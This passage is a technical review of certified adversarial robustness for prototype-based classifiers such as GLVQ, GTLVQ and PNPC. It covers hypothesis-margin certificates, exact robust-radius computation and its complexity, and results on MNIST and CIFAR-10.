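GTLVQ with ten prototypes per class kept 77% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, 25 percentage points more than the adversarially trained network. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the adversarially trained network did better. Madry and colleagues had trained it against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, whereas GLVQ and GTLVQ learned with straight-line distances. GLVQ and GTLVQ still did somewhat better than the ordinary network under ℓ∞ attacks. Half of the test images needed an ℓ∞ change of at least 0.19 to fool GTLVQ, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary network.

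More prototypes made every LVQ model more accurate and harder to fool. Many of the altered images that fooled GLVQ and GTLVQ resembled a blend of two digits. For instance, one attack on GTLVQ had to close the ring at the top of a 4 to turn it into a 9.

These figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and some of the attacks were weak. Against GLVQ, a single gradient step in the ℓ2 norm found no adversarial example for more than half of the test images. Saralajew and colleagues suggested that the models withstood the attacks because their training enlarges the hypothesis margin in pixel space, but they didn't prove that this gives a guarantee for their models.

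### How far the prototypes may move

In 2002, Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues distinguished two kinds of margin in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm*. The sample margin is how far an image can move before its class changes, which is the same as the robust radius. The hypothesis margin is how far the prototypes can move before the image's class changes, if each can move independently in any direction. They preferred the hypothesis margin because the sample margin was hard to compute and could change drastically after a small shift in the prototypes.

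The worst case for an image is easy to describe. The closest prototype of the predicted class, w⁺, moves straight away from the image, while the closest prototype of any other class, w⁻, moves straight towards it. Each unit of movement then reduces the gap between the two distances by two units. The hypothesis margin is therefore half the gap:

m = ½ × (d(x, w⁻) − d(x, w⁺)).

For the image at (1, 3), this gives ½ × (4.243 − 3.162), or 0.54. If the A prototype moves 0.54 away from the image and the B prototype moves 0.54 towards it, both end up 3.70 from the image. Any larger movement of this kind would change the image's class.

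Crammer and colleagues wanted to predict how well a classifier would do on new data, not to defend it against attackers. They proved that its error rate is bounded by the share of training images with a margin below a chosen threshold, plus a penalty. The penalty shrinks with more training images or a higher threshold and grows with the number of prototypes, but it stays bounded no matter how many pixels the images have. They also showed that LVQ1 and LVQ2.1 nearly follow the gradient of losses based on the hypothesis margin, so LVQ had been enlarging this margin since the 1980s.

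### From prototypes to pixels

The triangle inequality connects the hypothesis margin, which is about moving the prototypes, to an attack, which moves the image. Suppose the attacker replaces the image x with an altered image x′ at distance s from x.

1. The distance to w⁺ grows by at most s: d(x′, w⁺) ≤ d(x, w⁺) + s.
2. The distance to any prototype v of another class shrinks by at most s. Since v is no closer to x than w⁻ is, d(x′, v) ≥ d(x, v) − s ≥ d(x, w⁻) − s.
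3. Subtracting the first line from the second gives d(x′, v) − d(x′, w⁺) ≥ d(x, w⁻) − d(x, w⁺) − 2s = 2(m − s).

If s is smaller than m, the right-hand side is positive. The altered image is then closer to w⁺ than to any prototype of another class, so the predicted class stays the same. The hypothesis margin is therefore a certificate, because it is a lower bound on the robust radius.

In the example, no change smaller than 0.54 can switch the label of the image at (1, 3) to B. This guarantee is cautious, because the true robust radius is 1. Moving the image affects the distances in the same way as moving all prototypes together by the same amount in the opposite direction. The hypothesis margin also allows for each prototype moving in its own worst direction, which an attacker usually can't reproduce by changing the image.

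The margin equals the distance to the boundary when moving the image in one direction increases its distance to the nearer prototype and decreases its distance to the other as fast as possible. For example, an image at (0, 0), on the A prototype, has distances 0 and 4 and a margin of 2, and the boundary is 2 away. Saralajew and colleagues used this case in 2020 to show that no formula using only the two distances can give a larger bound that holds for every input.

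### The 2020 theorems

Crammer and colleagues had considered only straight-line distance and a finite number of prototypes. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues proved the result for any distance that comes from a seminorm. A seminorm measures the size of a change and has three properties:

- It is never negative.
- Doubling a change doubles its size.
- The size of two changes combined is at most the sum of their sizes.

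Unlike a norm, a seminorm may give some non-zero changes a size of zero. For example, a seminorm that ignores the border of an image gives a size of zero to any change that affects only the border. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are also seminorms.

They proved that, for any such distance, the formula above gives the hypothesis margin exactly, and that this margin never exceeds the robust radius measured in the same seminorm. Both results also hold for infinitely many prototypes, so GTLVQ's predictions can be certified too, using the distances to its closest surfaces.

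Voráček and Hein later pointed out that the lower bound doesn't need the scaling property. Their proof is essentially the three lines above, and it also works for distances between objects that cannot be added or multiplied by a number. The bound does need the triangle inequality, which squared distances violate. In the example, half the difference between the squared distances is 4, but the true radius is 1. A GLVQ model can be trained with squared distances, but computing a certificate requires their square roots.

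The certificate takes only one extra subtraction and a comparison per image, because the model already finds the closest prototype of each class when it classifies the image. It subtracts the distance to the closest prototype overall from the distance to the closest prototype of any other class, then compares the result with 2ε, where ε is the size of change the model should withstand. Developers can therefore track certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy throughout training.

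### Losses that enlarge the margin

A triplet loss compares an input with one example of the right class and one of a wrong class. The simplest such loss for prototypes is d⁺ − d⁻. For a correctly classified image, this is minus twice the hypothesis margin, so lowering the loss by 1 raises the certificate by 0.5. To train for a particular perturbation size ε, Saralajew and colleagues used

max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε),

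which stops pushing once the image has a margin of ε.

The GLVQ loss is a triplet loss divided by d⁺ + d⁻. The division keeps training stable but changes the relative weight of images with large and small margins. With squared distances, training still favors a small d⁺ relative to d⁻, because (d⁺)² − (d⁻)² = (d⁺ + d⁻)(d⁺ − d⁻).

On MNIST, the GLVQ loss often gave higher certified accuracy at almost every perturbation size than the loss with a fixed ε. Certified accuracy also tended to keep improving as long as the loss fell. Saralajew and colleagues therefore advise against the common practice of ending training when accuracy on unaltered images stops rising.

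### Certified accuracy, and the collapse of RSLVQ

To test whether the loss matters, they also trained robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ), which despite its name has no such guarantee. It treats each prototype as the centre of a bell-shaped probability distribution and computes the probability of class c as

P(c | x) = Σ exp(−d(x, w)²) over the prototypes w of class c, divided by the same sum over all prototypes.

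RSLVQ learns by minimising cross-entropy, as most neural networks do. It is not strictly a nearest prototype classifier, because several moderately close prototypes can together outweigh the closest one.

The table shows accuracies converted from the error rates in the paper. For ℓ∞, GLVQ measured distances in the ℓ∞ norm, and the attack was PGD with 200 steps and three random starts. For ℓ2, GLVQ and GTLVQ used straight-line distance, and the attack was Carlini-Wagner. RSLVQ used straight-line distance throughout.

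| Dataset and limit | Model | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | GLVQ | 96.3% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | RSLVQ | 98.3% | 6.0% | – |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | GLVQ | 96.3% | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | RSLVQ | 98.3% | 0.0% | – |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.6% | 34.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | GTLVQ | 97.1% | 74.1% | 44.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | RSLVQ | 98.3% | 15.7% | – |
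| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | GLVQ | 40.7% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | RSLVQ | 45.3% | 1.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | GLVQ | 48.6% | 41.6% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | GTLVQ | 59.5% | 51.0% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | RSLVQ | 45.3% | 24.7% | – |

RSLVQ was the most accurate model on unaltered digits, but an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 was enough to make it misclassify almost all of them. Its use of straight-line distance doesn't explain this, because a GLVQ model that also used it kept 81.6% accuracy at the same limit.

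The squared distances in the example suggest why cross-entropy provides so little protection. They differ by 8, so RSLVQ would give class A a probability of 99.97%. The loss would then be almost zero, and further training would hardly enlarge the margin of 0.54. The GLVQ loss is −0.29, still far from its minimum of −1. However, RSLVQ differs from GLVQ in both its loss and its decision rule, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

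Certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack in the ℓ∞ norm, but in the ℓ2 norm on MNIST, GLVQ's certified accuracy is 33 percentage points lower than its accuracy under attack. Voráček and Hein later computed a true robust accuracy of 67.1% for the same model, so most of this gap arises because the hypothesis margin underestimates the model's robustness.

The gap is probably smaller in ℓ∞ because a single pixel determines each ℓ∞ distance. This pixel often differs between prototypes, so an attacker can increase one distance and reduce the other at once, each by the full size of the perturbation. For instance, an image at (2, 1) has an ℓ∞ distance of 2 from a prototype at (0, 0), due to the first pixel, and 4 from a prototype at (1, 5), due to the second. The margin is 1. Raising both pixels by 1 makes both distances 3, so the margin equals the true radius. In ℓ2, the same image has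 a margin of 0.94 and a true radius of 1.18.

On CIFAR-10, low accuracy limits the value of the guarantees. GTLVQ had certificates of the required size for 44.0% of the test images, but it misclassified 40.5% even without an attack. Saralajew and colleagues expected difficulties with larger photographs unless someone first found suitable features.

### Guarantees in another norm

Each certificate holds in the norm that the classifier uses to measure distance. A classifier with ℓ2 distances can also provide an ℓ∞ certificate, because a change of at most ε in each of n pixels has an ℓ2 size of at most √n × ε. An ℓ2 margin m therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of m/√n. An ℓ∞ margin is also a valid ℓ2 certificate, though usually a small one, because the ℓ2 size of a change is never smaller than its ℓ∞ size.

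Dividing by √n makes the ℓ∞ certificate much smaller than the ℓ2 margin. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.1 requires an ℓ2 margin of 2.8. The GLVQ model with straight-line distance had such a margin for under 3% of the test images, although it classified 81.6% correctly under attack. The conversion works better at the smaller limits typically used for CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, the corresponding model had 25.5% certified accuracy and 35.6% accuracy under attack.

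### Why a learned distance can look fragile

Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) learns which combinations of inputs matter, along with its prototypes. It multiplies differences by a learned matrix Q before measuring their length:

d(x, w) = ‖Q(x − w)‖₂.

Users can inspect Q to see which inputs influence the decision, and medical researchers have used it to find biomarkers of malignant adrenal tumours. With one prototype per class, GMLVQ classified 88% of MNIST test digits correctly in the 2019 study, five percentage points more than GLVQ. But it was by far the easiest model to fool. Even with 49 prototypes per class, its accuracy was only 3% at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5.

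This result does not contradict the theorem. The hypothesis margin is a valid certificate when the size of a change δ is measured by ‖Qδ‖₂, because ‖Qδ‖₂ is a seminorm. A pixel-based attack is designed to find changes that are small when measured in pixels but that Q makes large.

For example, suppose that the prototypes lie at (0, 0) and (4, 1), and the image is identical to the first. The straight-line distance between the prototypes is 4.12, so the margin and the robust radius are both 2.06. Now suppose that Q ignores the first pixel and multiplies the second by 20. The distance between the prototypes rises to 20 and the margin to 10, but raising the second pixel by just 0.5 moves the image to the boundary. The robust radius, measured in pixel values, is therefore only about a quarter of what it was. Dividing the margin by the largest factor by which Q can stretch a change, here 20, gives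 a certificate that is valid for changes in pixel values.

Training tends to produce such matrices. According to Saralajew and colleagues, GMLVQ often collapses some directions, which helps it generalise but may heavily distort others. GTLVQ also ignores some directions, but its projections never lengthen a change, and it was among the most robust models in the same tests. Penalising collapsed directions in GMLVQ might help, but the known method was numerically unstable, and Saralajew and colleagues could not train a suitable model for MNIST with it.

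Whether GMLVQ is fragile therefore depends on the threat model. If an attacker can change individual pixels, as in most image benchmarks, it is fragile, and a large margin in the learned distance does not guarantee robustness to those changes. The problem is worse with a deep backbone, which can amplify changes by different amounts for different images.

### Rejecting possible adversarial inputs

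A certificate is also useful when someone may already have altered the image that the classifier receives. Suppose an attacker changed the original by at most ε and this changed its predicted class. The original then lies within ε of the received image and has a different predicted class, so the robust radius of the received image is at most ε. The hypothesis margin never exceeds the robust radius, so it is also at most ε. A classifier that rejects every image with a margin of ε or less therefore rejects every successful attack within that limit.

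Sato and Yamada had already used a similar filter in 1995, to avoid mistakes rather than attacks. They calculated that rejecting the 0.08% of characters with μ too close to zero would have removed all errors in their test.

Security against larger attacks requires rejecting more unaltered images. With GLVQ and ℓ∞ distances on MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 would reject about 6% of unaltered test images, and a threshold of 0.3 about 20%. They show the first ten images rejected at 0.1. The model had classified seven of them correctly, including three nines whose closest prototype from another class was a 4. It had misclassified the other three, so rejecting them was useful.

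The filter has no effect on attacks larger than ε, and it doesn't correct images that the model misclassified before any attack. An attacker may also try to get a legitimate image rejected. Since a change of size s can lower the margin by at most s, an image with a margin above 2ε will pass the filter after any change of size up to ε. At a threshold of ε = 0.3, this protects only images with an original margin above 0.6.

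## How large is the true robust radius, and can it be computed?

The hypothesis margin is quick to compute, but for most images it is much smaller than the true robust radius. If a nearest prototype classifier uses straight-line (ℓ2) distance, the boundary between any two prototypes is flat, and a computer can find the exact radius in about half a second for an MNIST digit. For one GLVQ model, at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.58, exact computation raised the proven accuracy from 34.4% to 67.1% without changing the model.

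### The distance to the boundary

Suppose an image x is at distance d⁺ from a prototype w⁺ of the predicted class and at distance d⁻ from a prototype w⁻ of another class. An attacker adds a change δ to the image. Expanding the squared distances from the altered image to the two prototypes gives

‖x + δ − w⁻‖² − ‖x + δ − w⁺‖² = (d⁻)² − (d⁺)² − 2 δ · (w⁻ − w⁺),

where the dot stands for the dot product. The term ‖δ‖² occurs in both squared distances and cancels, so only a weighted sum of the pixel changes remains. The boundary, where the right-hand side is zero, is therefore flat. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general.

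To reach the boundary, the attacker must make δ · (w⁻ − w⁺) equal to half of (d⁻)² − (d⁺)². The most efficient way is to move parallel to the line from w⁺ to w⁻, because a change of length s in that direction gives a dot product of s × ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖. The smallest successful change therefore has length

r = ((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖).

In the earlier example, the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the image is at (1, 3). Its squared distances to them are 10 and 18, so r = 8/8 = 1.0, compared with a hypothesis margin of 0.54.

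Since (d⁻)² − (d⁺)² = (d⁻ − d⁺)(d⁻ + d⁺), and the hypothesis margin m is half of d⁻ − d⁺, the radius can also be written as

r = m × (d⁺ + d⁻)/‖w⁺ − w⁻‖.

In the example, the factor after m is 7.40/4, or 1.85. This factor is never less than 1, because the route between the two prototypes via the image can't be shorter than the direct route. It equals 1 only if the image lies on the straight segment between them.

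### Tight at some points, loose on average

Saralajew and colleagues describe the hypothesis margin as a "tight" lower bound, meaning it equals the robust radius for at least some inputs. Such a bound can still be far below the robust radius for almost every image. The table shows what happens when the example image moves straight up, parallel to the boundary.

| Image | Distances to the prototypes | Hypothesis margin | True radius |
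|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 and 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 and 3.16 | 0.87 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 3.16 and 4.24 | 0.54 | 1 |
| (1, 10) | 10.05 and 10.44 | 0.20 | 1 |
| (1, 30) | 30.02 and 30.15 | 0.07 | 1 |

Real images tend to resemble the lower rows. A handwritten digit differs from its closest prototype in slant, stroke width and many other ways, most of which have little to do with how the two prototypes differ. These unrelated differences increase both distances without bringing the image closer to the boundary. For a prototype classifier that Voráček and Hein trained on MNIST, the hypothesis margin averaged 0.39, while the true ℓ2 radius averaged 1.99.

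### Attacks measured in other norms

The boundary stays the same if the attacker's limit is in another norm, but the most efficient direction changes. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit should put the entire change into the pixel where the two prototypes differ most. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit should move every pixel by the full amount, because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

For attacks measured in other norms, only the denominator of r changes. For ℓ1 attacks, ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖ becomes the largest difference between the prototypes in any one pixel (their ℓ∞ distance). For ℓ∞ attacks, it becomes the sum of the differences over all pixels (their ℓ1 distance). In general, it is the dual norm of w⁺ − w⁻, which is the largest dot product between that vector and a change of size 1.

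The next table uses prototypes at (0, 0) and (3, 4) and an image at (1, 1). The squared distances are 2 and 13, so the numerator is always 11.

| Attack norm | Denominator | Robust radius | Closest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 × 4 | 1.375 | (1, 2.375) |
| ℓ2 | 2 × 5 | 1.1 | (1.66, 1.88) |
| ℓ∞ | 2 × 7 | 0.786 | (1.786, 1.786) |

This explains why converting an ℓ2 margin into an ℓ∞ certificate gave such weak results. The conversion divides by the square root of the number of pixels, so by 28 on MNIST, and this gives the exact ℓ∞ radius only if the two prototypes differ by the same amount in every pixel. If they differ by the same amount in 100 pixels and agree in the rest, the ℓ∞ radius is a tenth of the ℓ2 radius.

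### Several prototypes per class

With more prototypes, the attacker has to change the image so that some prototype of another class is at least as close as every prototype of the predicted class. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, introduced the first exact method for computing the smallest such change. They developed it for nearest-neighbour classifiers, but it works for any set of prototypes with ℓ2 distances.

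The method considers one prototype w of another class at a time. Each prototype of the predicted class adds one flat boundary that the image must cross before w can be the nearest prototype. Finding the smallest change that crosses all of these boundaries is a convex quadratic program for ℓ2 attacks and a linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Both can be solved in polynomial time. The robust radius is the size of the smallest such change over all prototypes of other classes.

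For example, suppose class A has a second prototype at (4, 4) as well as the one at (0, 0), and the class B prototype stays at (4, 0). The image is again at (1, 3). To get closer to B than to (0, 0), it must cross the vertical line where the first value is 2. To get closer to B than to (4, 4), it must cross the horizontal line where the second value is 2. Each line is 1 away from the image, but the nearest point that satisfies both conditions is where the lines cross, at (2, 2), which is 1.41 away.

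Wang and colleagues showed that measuring the smallest change along straight lines from an image to examples of other classes can overestimate the radius by any factor. Other researchers had claimed that the smallest change always lies on such a line. With one prototype per class, an image at (1, 30) would have to move more than 10 units towards the other class's prototype at (4, 0) to reach the boundary, although the boundary is 1 unit away. Mapping out the whole region that belongs to each prototype would give the right answer, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

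Solving thousands of quadratic programs per image would also be slow, so a cheaper bound is useful. Let ρᵢⱼ be the distance from the image to the boundary between prototype i of the predicted class and prototype j of another class, or 0 if the image is already past it. Then

robust radius ≥ min over j of (max over i of ρᵢⱼ).

For prototype j to win, the image must cross all the boundaries around j, so the change must be at least as large as the distance to the farthest boundary. The attacker can choose any j, so the smallest of these distances is a lower bound on the robust radius. Wang and colleagues derived this bound for classifiers with ℓ2 distances, and Voráček and Hein extended it to other distances and to limits on pixel values.

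Voráček and Hein also give a quick test for whether the bound is exact. It uses the point closest to the image on the boundary between prototypes i and j, the pair that determines the bound. If prototype j is at least as close to that point as every prototype of the predicted class, the point is a successful attack, so the bound equals the radius. In the example, the bound is 1 and the closest point on the vertical line is (2, 3). The A prototype at (4, 4) is closer to that point than B is, so the test fails, and only the quadratic program gives the correct value of 1.41.

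### Attack and proof from the same calculation

Each quadratic program has a corresponding program called its dual. Any permitted solution of the original program is a successful attack and gives an upper bound on the radius. Any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original program's optimal value, and the two programs have the same optimal value. A solver can therefore abandon a program as soon as a lower bound from its dual rules out an attack smaller than the smallest found so far. The formula for ρᵢⱼ comes from a dual solution that uses only one boundary.

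Wang and colleagues used this to speed up the nearest-neighbour calculation on MNIST. Each test image has about 54,000 training examples of other classes, each with its own quadratic program. They sorted these examples by distance and discarded those whose lower bound was too high, which left an average of 2.5 programs to solve per image. Computing the exact radius for 100 images took just under three minutes.

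The true robust radius averaged 1.49 in the ℓ2 norm, and the quick lower bound averaged 1.37. Moving an image straight towards a nearby example of another class changed its classification after an average distance of 1.85. The best earlier attack tested, which used gradients of a smoothed version of the classifier, overestimated the radius by about 8%.

Exact computation becomes much harder if several neighbours vote on the class, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of voters. Wang and colleagues could still compute lower and upper bounds on the radius. For a classifier that distinguishes 0 from 8, these averaged 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour, but 2.18 and 3.79 with nine.

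### Limits on pixel values

The formulas above allow the attacker to use pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no real image has. Ruling these out can increase the radius but never reduce it. Suppose a completely black image of two pixels, (0, 0), has a prototype of its own class at (0, 0.6) and one of another class at (0.8, 0). The hypothesis margin is 0.1. The closest point on the boundary is 0.14 away, at (0.112, −0.084), but its second pixel has a negative brightness. Since that pixel can't get any darker than 0, the attacker has to raise the first one by 0.175, which makes the radius 0.175.

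The search for the closest permitted point in an ℓ2 attack starts at the image and moves parallel to the line between the two prototypes. Whenever a pixel reaches 0 or 1, it stays there while the others keep changing, until the image reaches the boundary. Sorting the pixels by when they reach their limits makes this search almost as fast as the simple formula.

Voráček and Hein measured how much each refinement adds for their MNIST classifier, which has 4,000 prototypes.

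| Method | Average ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | 0.39 |
| Distances to boundaries, any pixel values | 1.86 |
| Distances to boundaries, pixel values between 0 and 1 | 1.96 |
| Exact radius, pixel values between 0 and 1 | 1.99 |

Most of the improvement comes from the hyperplane formula. The pixel limits add 0.10, and accounting for several boundaries at once adds another 0.03.

Pixel limits may matter more for ℓ∞ attacks. Wang and colleagues computed a robust accuracy of 72.9% for the nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 without these limits. Voráček and Hein certified 78.3% with them. The limits probably explain much of the difference, although clean accuracy differed slightly between the two experiments.

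### The certification algorithm

Voráček and Hein combine these ideas in an algorithm that does the cheap calculations first. For a correctly classified image, it works as follows:

1. Find the closest prototype of the predicted class.
2. Compute the distance from the image to the boundary between this prototype and each prototype of another class. Use the simple formula first, and add the pixel limits only where they could affect the smallest value.
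3. Take the smallest of these distances as a certificate. It is never smaller than the hypothesis margin.
4. Test whether the corresponding boundary point is a successful attack. If it is, the certificate is the exact radius and the calculation ends.
5. Otherwise, solve the quadratic or linear program for the prototype that gave the smallest distance. The answer is the size of a real attack, so it is an upper bound on the radius.
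6. Solve the program for each remaining prototype of another class whose distance from step 2 is below the current upper bound. Lower the upper bound whenever a smaller attack turns up.
7. When no such prototype is left, the upper bound is the exact radius.

Because step 1 uses only the closest prototype, step 2 needs only 3,600 calculations per image when each of ten classes has 400 prototypes. Comparing every prototype of the predicted class with every prototype of the other classes would take 1.44 million.

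The next table shows how the algorithm performed on two classifiers with ℓ2 distances. The third column gives the share of correctly classified images for which the test in step 4 succeeded. The fourth gives the average number of programs for the rest.

| Classifier | Attack norm | Solved by step 4 | Programs per remaining image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,000 prototypes | ℓ1 | 43.8% | 1.86 | 0.54 s |
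| MNIST, 4,000 prototypes | ℓ2 | 32.6% | 1.77 | 0.49 s |
| MNIST, 4,000 prototypes | ℓ∞ | 21.3% | 2.75 | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1,280 prototypes | ℓ1 | 75.8% | 1.54 | 0.76 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1,280 prototypes | ℓ2 | 73.0% | 1.35 | 0.25 s |
| CIFAR-10, 1,280 prototypes | ℓ∞ | 72.2% | 1.43 | 0.9 s |

If a lower bound is enough, the calculation can stop at step 3. Computing the lower bounds for all 10,000 MNIST test images took 33 seconds for ℓ2 attacks, 131 seconds for ℓ∞ and 188 seconds for ℓ1. An even simpler version took under two seconds and certified an ℓ2 robust accuracy of 67%, while the exact figure is 73%.

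### What the hypothesis margin had missed

Voráček and Hein applied the exact method to the GLVQ models with ℓ2 distances that Saralajew and colleagues trained in 2020. The table compares the results with the earlier certificates and attacks. In the ℓ∞ rows, the earlier certificates come from converting the ℓ2 margin.

| Dataset and limit | Certified by hypothesis margin | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
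|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | 34.4% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | under 3% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 38.1% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 25.5% | 35.2% | 35.6% |

The attacks had come within one percentage point of the true value in every row, so the weak proof caused nearly all of the gap. Saralajew and colleagues had acknowledged that their certificates were often too weak in any norm other than the classifier's own, and the exact method also overcomes this drawback.

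The hypothesis margin remains useful because it also covers models such as GTLVQ. The boundary between two of GTLVQ's flat surfaces is generally curved, so the hyperplane formula doesn't apply. The exact method for ordinary prototypes therefore can't narrow the gap between GTLVQ's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

### Why other distances are harder

With ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distances, the boundary between two prototypes usually has corners, and the region closer to one prototype need not be convex. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard the calculation is for every combination of classifier distance and attack norm. The first table covers a single pair of prototypes without pixel limits, where d is the number of pixel values.

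| Classifier distance | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | d log d |
| ℓ2 | d | d | d |
| ℓ∞ | d | d log d | d |

The second table is for the exact radius with any number of prototypes and pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Classifier distance | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
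| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A problem is "NP-hard" if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. One of these problems, 3-SAT, explains the bottom row. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

Voráček and Hein translate any such list into a classifier with ℓ∞ distances. Each variable becomes a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and there is one extra pixel. The prototypes are as follows:

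- One prototype of another class has the value 3 in the extra pixel and 0 everywhere else. Every permitted image is at least 2 away from it.
- Each condition becomes a prototype of the predicted class. It has −1 where the condition accepts "true", 2 where it accepts "false", and 0 elsewhere. The condition above becomes (−1, 2, −1, 0).

A permitted image is at most 2 away from a condition's prototype, and exactly 2 away only if at least one pixel has a value that satisfies the condition. So the other class's prototype can be as close to the image as every condition's prototype only if the image satisfies every condition. Deciding whether any attack can succeed is therefore as hard as solving 3-SAT.

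The problem is hard because a single pixel is enough to make an ℓ∞ distance large. The attacker has to choose a pixel for each prototype of the predicted class, and these choices can conflict. The proof covers the worst case, so prototypes from ordinary training could be easier to handle.

With ℓ1 distances, the robust radius can be hard to compute even for a single pair of prototypes. Suppose a pixel's value is below that of both prototypes. Raising it reduces both distances equally until it reaches the lower of the two prototype values, so this part of the change makes the perturbation larger without helping the attacker. Choosing which pixels are worth changing is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.

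Under an ℓ∞ limit, this difficulty disappears because each pixel can move up to the limit regardless of how far the others move. The best attack moves each pixel towards its value in the chosen prototype of another class and stops if it reaches that value. The same attack is best against every prototype of the predicted class, so the bound from pairs of prototypes is exact.

Certificates can be good even when computing the exact radius is NP-hard. For a classifier with ℓ∞ distances on MNIST, the average ℓ∞ certificate was 0.3545 with the hypothesis margin and 0.3616 with the pairwise bound and pixel limits. The improvement is small because the hypothesis margin was already close to the true radius. For the ℓ∞ version of GLVQ at a perturbation size of 0.3, the better bound raised certified accuracy from 79.4% to 80.8%. AutoAttack lowered accuracy under attack from 83.6% to 81.0%, so the true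 robust accuracy is between 80.8% and 81.0%.

### Training on the bound

Because the bound is so cheap, Voráček and Hein could also use it for training. They call the result a provably adversarially robust nearest prototype classifier (PNPC). Training moves the prototypes to maximise the average of

min(lower bound on the robust radius, R)

over the training images. If the model misclassifies an image, its bound counts as negative, so the image still contributes to training. The cap R prevents the model from giving a few images a very large radius at the expense of many others. Training took a few hours on a laptop.

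If the model classifies every image correctly, this average equals the area under the certified accuracy curve from size 0 to size R. For example, suppose half the images have a radius of 1, the other half have a radius of 3, and R is 2. The capped average is 1.5. Certified accuracy is 100% up to size 1 and 50% from there to size 2, so the area is also 1.5.

The GLVQ loss is less directly related to certified accuracy. With squared distances, both GLVQ and PNPC use the difference (d⁻)² − (d⁺)², but GLVQ divides it by the sum of the squared distances, giving a unitless ratio, while PNPC divides it by twice the distance between the prototypes, giving a radius in pixel values.

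The next table gives exact ℓ2 robust accuracy on MNIST.

| Classifier | Prototypes | Unaltered images | 1.5 | 1.58 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 4,000 | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| GLVQ | 2,560 | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 60,000 | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |

PNPC's certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58 is 38.6 percentage points higher than the 34.4% reported for GLVQ in 2020. Better certification accounts for 32.7 of these points, and the new model for the other 5.9. Some of those 5.9 points may come from PNPC's larger number of prototypes rather than its training objective.

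PNPC with ℓ2 distances also has guarantees in several norms at once. It correctly classified 85.8% of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 1 in ℓ1, 0.3 in ℓ2 or 0.1 in ℓ∞, compared with 80.9% for GLVQ. Both figures equal the accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks caused no further errors.

Training on the bound didn't help in every setting. With ℓ∞ distances on MNIST, PNPC had lower certified accuracy than GLVQ at perturbation sizes 0.1 (91.2% against 93.5%) and 0.3 (78.7% against 80.8%). It did better only at 0.4 (65.6% against 61.3%). On CIFAR-10, PNPC with ℓ2 distances had slightly higher certified accuracy than GLVQ at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 36/255 (41.9% against 41.5%), but lower at 0.25 (36.4% against 37.9%).

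The main problem on CIFAR-10 is that PNPC classifies only 49.2% of unaltered images correctly. Computing the robust radius exactly can't raise that accuracy.

### Later uses of the geometry

Later research has used the same geometry to explain decisions. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change to get a different class. Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026), in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, construct such inputs without a search. They propose three candidates, illustrated here with the image at (1, 3) and one prototype per class, at (0, 0) and (4, 0):

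- The closest point on the boundary, (2, 3), changes the image as little as possible.
- The point where a straight line from the image to the other prototype crosses the boundary, (2, 2), makes the image more like that prototype.
- The midpoint between the two prototypes, (2, 0), ignores the details of the image, which may be useful if the image is noisy.

Kaden and colleagues tried all three on MNIST with three prototypes per class, and the pictures differed considerably. With several prototypes, a candidate may be closer to some other prototype, so they recommend checking that the model assigns it the intended class. The pairwise bound can be smaller than the true radius for the same reason. They suggest using the hypothesis margin in future to find counterfactuals that are more securely inside the new class.

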